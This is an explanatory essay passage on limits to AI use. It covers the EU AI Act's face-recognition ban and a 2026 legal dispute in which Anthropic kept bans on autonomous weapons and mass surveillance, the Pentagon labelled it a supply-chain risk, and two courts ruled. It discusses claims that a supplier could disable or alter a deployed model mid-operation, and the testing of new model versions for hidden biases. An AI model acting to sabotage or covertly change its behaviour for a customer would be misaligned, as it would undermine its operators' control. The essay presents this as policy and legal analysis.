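The AI Act's ban on most live face recognition would make sense even if the software never made a mistake, because such software would let a government follow everyone who walked down a street. Decisions about where to use deep learning therefore can't always be based on error rates alone. The Act doesn't cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, where some of the most serious errors could occur.

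### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute in the United States tested whether a supplier can set such limits for a military customer. Defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

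Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two bans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mainly because today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones may eventually be critical for defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, and more reliable models would not remove that objection.

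This restriction depends on how autonomous the system is, and a supplier could lift it as the evidence improves. But Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, no test result and no level of reliability that would be enough. From the statement alone, a customer can't check the claim or know what would lead the company to lift the restriction.

The government's answer was mostly about who should decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. In a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would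 label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael later said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

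The government has a serious point. An operation has a new way to fail if its commander must wait for a supplier's permission, and voters can't remove a company's executives. However, the California court found that Anthropic had no means of accessing, changing or shutting down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also couldn't see how the department used Claude or technically enforce its usage limits, which existed only in the contract.

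### Two designations under two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to block the second designation while the case continued |
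| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

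The D.C. Circuit appeals court had written in April that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. It later upheld the designation under a broader 2018 law, which covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

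As the majority said, and the experiments with retrained networks showed, a new version can behave differently from the old one. But a customer can test each version before using it. The California court noted that the department and outside cloud providers already did so with Claude, and that the government didn't explain in the record why those tests would miss hidden biases or a drop in performance.

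On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government almost unchecked power over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, when the second designation was still in force, Morse thought the court would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

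The two courts' rulings could affect whether suppliers disclose their models' limits, though neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. In dissent, Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. A supplier that knows its model fails in some situations would then have a reason to leave that limit out of the contract, even though it may understand those failures better than the customer.
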